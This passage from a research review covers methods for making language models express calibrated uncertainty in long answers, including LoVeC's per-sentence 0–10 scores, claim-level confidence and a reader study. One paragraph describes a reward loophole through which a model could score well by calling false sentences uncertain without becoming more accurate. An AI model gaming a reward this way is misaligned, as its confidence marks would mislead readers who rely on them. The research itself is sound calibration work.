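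The researchers asked each model every short question five times and counted a fact as unknown to the model only if all five answers were wrong. This is a generous definition of knowledge, since hedging would be reasonable for a model that is right only once in five attempts.

Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were told to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. None flagged more than 6% of the facts it did not know, whether it was writing paragraphs or short answers.

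Next they trained versions of Llama 3 8B to hedge, using short answers, long answers or a mixture. The table shows how often each version flagged facts as uncertain. The percentages for known facts are approximate and are calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Paragraphs: unknown facts flagged | Paragraphs: known facts flagged | Short answers: unknown facts flagged | Short answers: known facts flagged |
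|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Short answers only | 13% | 9% | 39% | 14% |
| Long answers only | 41% | 17% | 71% | 37% |
| Mixture, 70% long | 34% | 17% | 38% | 15% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers helps with short ones but not the other way round. The table strongly supports the second part. After training on short answers, Llama distinguished unknown facts from known ones fairly well in short answers (39% against 14%) but hardly at all in paragraphs (13% against 9%). So hedging well in short answers is weak evidence that a model will hedge in the right places in a paragraph.

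Llama flagged many more unknown facts in short answers after training on long ones, but this was partly because it hedged on about half of the short questions. A fairer measure is the share of facts that a model handled properly, either by stating a known fact correctly or by flagging an unknown one. By this measure, Llama scored 65.0% on short questions after training on long answers and 63.7% after training on short ones. Mistral did better after training on short answers, scoring 64.1% compared with 60.8% after training on long ones.

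In paragraphs, long training raised Llama's score on this measure only from 50.7% to 51.1%. The model flagged many more unknown facts, but the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 82% to 58%. The mixture scored slightly higher, at 53.6%.

### A score from 0 to 10 after each sentence

A hedge of this kind is either present or absent, so nobody can check whether it expresses the right amount of doubt. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence to show how certain the model is that the sentence is correct. In a paragraph about stiff person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, the trained model falsely wrote that the usual treatment is antibiotics for an underlying infection, and it scored that sentence 2. It gave 7 to 9 to the correct sentences about symptoms, diagnosis and treatment.

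The training requests came from WildHallucinations, a collection of 7,919 people, places and things that users had mentioned to chatbots. The collection includes the top ten Google results for each one. A language model reads these results and rates every sentence in an answer from 0 (completely wrong) to 10 (completely right).

The training begins by having the model copy such ratings, so that it learns the format. In one version of LoVeC, reinforcement learning follows. If f is the rating and c the model's confidence, both divided by ten, the core of the reward for a sentence is

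f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

For a sentence that is completely right or wrong, this formula is the log score that *Rewarding Doubt* uses for single answers. It extends that score to partly right sentences, as the table shows.

| Sentence | Model writes 9 | Model writes 5 | Model writes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (f = 1) | −0.11 | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| Half right (f = 0.5) | −1.20 | −0.69 | −1.20 |
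| Wrong (f = 0) | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |

The model does best by stating the rating it expects on average. Zhang and colleagues then rescale the reward, raise it to the power 1.5 to exaggerate differences, and average it over the sentences. Because of the power, the reward is no longer strictly proper, but the effect is small. If a sentence has a 90% chance of being right, the ideal confidence becomes about 92%, and the best whole number is still 9.

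The reward is nearly as high for a false sentence given a confidence score of 0 as for a true one given 10, a loophole known from work on single answers. A bonus for correctness does little to close this loophole, since it adds at most 1.5 points to a maximum of about 32. The model does not seem to have exploited the loophole. On WildHallucinations, the average factuality of its sentences was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after, and its answers stayed about 130 words long.

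The other version of LoVeC uses preference training instead of a reward. The preferred reply is the model's paragraph with GPT-4o's rating after each sentence, and the rejected reply is the same paragraph with random wrong ratings. Because the sentences are identical, the model can learn only from the ratings. This version needs no new ratings during training, whereas reinforcement learning needs them for every paragraph the model samples. GPT-4o would have been too expensive for reinforcement learning, so a frozen copy of the model being trained rated those paragraphs.

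Both versions seem to teach the model more about the scale than copying does. The model trained only by copying had apparently not learned that 9 is closer to 10 than 0 is. After one true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, it gave its highest probabilities to 10, 0, 1 and 4, in that order. With the reward, the order was 10, 9, 8 and 7.

### Two tests of the scores

Zhang and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In the first test, a model writes its own paragraph and scores each sentence as it goes. This resembles ordinary use, but every model writes different sentences, and some may be easier to judge. In the second, the untrained model writes the paragraphs, and the trained models only score them, one sentence at a time, while able to see the scores they have already given.

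The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on WildHallucinations and on biographies, which were not part of the training. GPT-4o supplied the ratings for testing. ECE-M is the version of expected calibration error for graded answers, and rank correlation measures how closely the order of the scores matches that of the ratings.

| Method | WildHallucinations: Brier | WildHallucinations: ECE-M | WildHallucinations: rank correlation | Biographies: ECE-M | Biographies: rank correlation |
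|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted directly | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.012 |
| Untrained model, asked about a given sentence | 0.203 | 0.221 | 0.134 | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| Copying only, fixed text | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.511 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| LoVeC with reward, fixed text | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.570 | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| LoVeC with preferences, fixed text | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.604 | 0.073 | 0.656 |
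| LoVeC with reward, own text | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.631 | 0.111 | 0.687 |
| LoVeC with preferences, own text | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.621 | 0.061 | 0.674 |

LoVeC reached a rank correlation of 0.570 to 0.631, slightly above the 0.568 of the sampling method LUQ. Asking the untrained model to score a given sentence produced a correlation of only 0.134.

LoVeC's advantage in speed is much larger. It adds a few tokens to each sentence, while LUQ has to generate and compare extra answers. With Gemma 2 9B, LoVeC took about a twentieth as long as LUQ to write and score paragraphs on the 792 test subjects.

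The untrained model is another example of why one metric is not enough. Its ECE-M on WildHallucinations was 0.060, much better than LUQ's and slightly better than LoVeC's with the reward on its own text. But its rank correlation was only 0.091, so it had probably given nearly every sentence a score close to its average factuality. On biographies, where Llama 3 8B makes more mistakes, the untrained model's ECE-M rose to 0.241, which fits this explanation.

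Rank correlation can also be misleading. On fixed text from WildHallucinations, LUQ and LoVeC with the reward have almost the same correlation, but LUQ's ECE-M is more than eight times as high. Part of this gap arises because LoVeC was trained on thousands of rated paragraphs and LUQ on none. Rescaling LUQ's scores with some of those ratings might have closed much of the gap.

The same problem appeared when Zhang and colleagues tested the models on short TriviaQA questions. The model trained only by copying had an excellent ECE of 0.020, but its AUROC of 0.563 was close to chance. The two versions of LoVeC had ECEs of 0.063 and 0.069 and AUROCs of 0.692 and 0.712, which suggests some transfer from long answers to short ones. *Rewarding Doubt*, which trained on TriviaQA itself, reached a higher AUROC of 0.859.

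LUQ and LoVeC also seem to detect different errors. Averaging LUQ's confidence with that of LoVeC's preference version raised the rank correlation on biographies from 0.674 to 0.725, but increased ECE-M from 0.061 to 0.180.

### What the score of a sentence means

A sentence can contain several claims, so a single score for it can be ambiguous, just as it can for a paragraph. LoVeC prompts the model to rate how certain it is that the sentence is correct, which suggests that a 5 means an even chance. But the instructions for rating reserve 4 to 6 for sentences that mix accurate and inaccurate information. If a sentence gives a person's birthplace and profession, the model may be sure that the profession is right and the birthplace wrong, or it may think it equally likely that both are right or both are wrong. The average rating is 5 in either case, so the reward favours a 5. A reader who sees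 the 5 can't tell whether the model thinks half the sentence is wrong or is unsure about all of it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) makes a further distinction in its prompts. In one, the model scores from 0 to 1 how certain it is that each sentence is factually correct. In another, it rates how certain it is internally about the content, whether or not the content is correct. A model that always repeats the same misconception could honestly give itself a high score on the second prompt, but a reader deciding what to check needs the score from the first.

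It is also unclear how well LoVeC finds the false sentence within a paragraph. The correlations pool sentences from all the paragraphs, so they may partly reflect how well known each subject is. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores and ratings over each paragraph, the correlation for the reward version on fixed text rose from 0.570 to 0.725. Averaging removes noise, which may explain some of the rise, but they did not report correlations between sentences' scores and ratings within individual paragraphs.

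A false sentence can still get a high score. In one of their examples, a paragraph about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific evidence, the model wrote that the decision made a panel of scientific advisers responsible for evaluating expert evidence, and gave that sentence a score of 8. The trial judge is responsible, as the model wrote three sentences later with a score of 10.

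The ratings are another source of error, because they come from language models reading web pages. Zhang and colleagues had two people rate 312 sentences, and GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of the two people's ratings. That is good agreement about order, but a rank correlation would not show whether GPT-4o's ratings were consistently too high or too low.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that an automatic checker can often be wrong about the claims it marks as contradicted. They had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence score for each claim, and had Claude Sonnet 5 compare the claims with Wikipedia. Claude marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted, but the researchers inspected those 20 by hand and overturned 15 of the verdicts.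 Accepting Claude's verdicts would have made DeepSeek look far more overconfident.

After the corrections, DeepSeek's average confidence was 92% on claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% on the five it contradicted. The difference is small, and five false claims are too few to measure it precisely. Better models are harder to test this way, because collecting enough errors takes more text.

In all three of LoVeC's long-form test sets, the task is to write a factual description of a person, place or thing. So the results don't show whether the scores would work for an argument, a summary or advice, where it is less clear what makes a sentence correct.

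### Scores for claims and for steps

Scoring smaller units is one way to reduce the ambiguity. Liu and Wang trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about a request, list atomic claims with a confidence from 0 to 1 for each, and then write the final answer. The model can drop claims below a chosen confidence and print the score beside each one it keeps. This avoids having to split the finished text into claims, though a language model still checks the claims against web evidence during training.

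Liu and Wang tried a single reward for correct claims and accurate confidence, much like the one that works for single answers, but it largely failed. As the model learned to make more correct claims, it increasingly defaulted to high confidence, until about 95% of its confidence scores were above 0.9. The reward also compared whole replies that contained different claims, so it depended more on which claims were true than on whether the confidence was accurate.

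They therefore trained the two skills separately. For confidence, another language model corrected the scores in a reply but not the claims, and they trained Llama to prefer the corrected version. Later training added 0.4 points for each true claim and subtracted 0.6 for each false one, without adjusting the confidence scores. Under this rule, including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true.

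The table compares the result with the original model, whose confidence came from token probabilities.

| Test | Original: AUROC | Single reward: AUROC | Separate training: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench (requests from real users) | 0.541 | 0.620 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 0.591 | not reported | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 0.691 | not reported | 0.676 |

Separate training made the scores better at distinguishing true claims from false ones on two of the three tests, but at an AUROC of 0.67, a false claim still outscores a true one in a third of comparisons. On biographies, the original model had the better AUROC, ECE and Brier score. The trained model was much more accurate on biographies (65.9% against 45.7%), so some of its advantage to a reader came from making fewer doubtful claims rather than marking them better.

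In mathematics, a model can learn to judge each statement in a solution without having each one checked. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to flag doubtful steps, using only whether the final answer was correct. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much the ratio of right to wrong material improved when the model left out what it doubted. On a hard set of competition problems, flagging steps gave a gain of 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its gain from withholding whole answers was 0.806, so the model was much better at judging which solutions to doubt than which steps. The method also needs a final answer to check, which a biography doesn't have.

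### How readers use many marks

Even accurate scores leave readers with work to do, since a page of text may have dozens of them. In the *U-Lens* experiment, 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, had to check long answers before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They could make only five checks per answer, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

Each person worked with two displays. One labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, marked specific doubtful details and relations between statements, ranked them, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check. Both displays used the same estimates of support for single statements, which a small statistical model computed from signals such as token probabilities. The study therefore did not test confidence stated by a language model.

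| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on statements without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the third was not. With sentence labels, people wasted about a third of their checks on correct statements. Several said the labels marked too many sentences and didn't show them where to start. One objected, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" When a sentence contains several claims, a single score doesn't show which one is in doubt.

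The experiment does not show which feature of U-Lens helped, because the displays differed in several ways. No one checked an answer without marks, so it is also unknown whether the sentence labels were better than no marks.

More precise marks also had drawbacks. Six participants worried that following the marks interrupted their reading or made them miss the overall sense. Some said they would ignore errors in unmarked text, and one could not imagine checking an unmarked sentence. For such readers, a false statement with a high score is worse than one with no score. Someone who checked only the sentences scored below 8 in the paragraph on *Daubert* would have accepted the panel of scientific advisers as fact.
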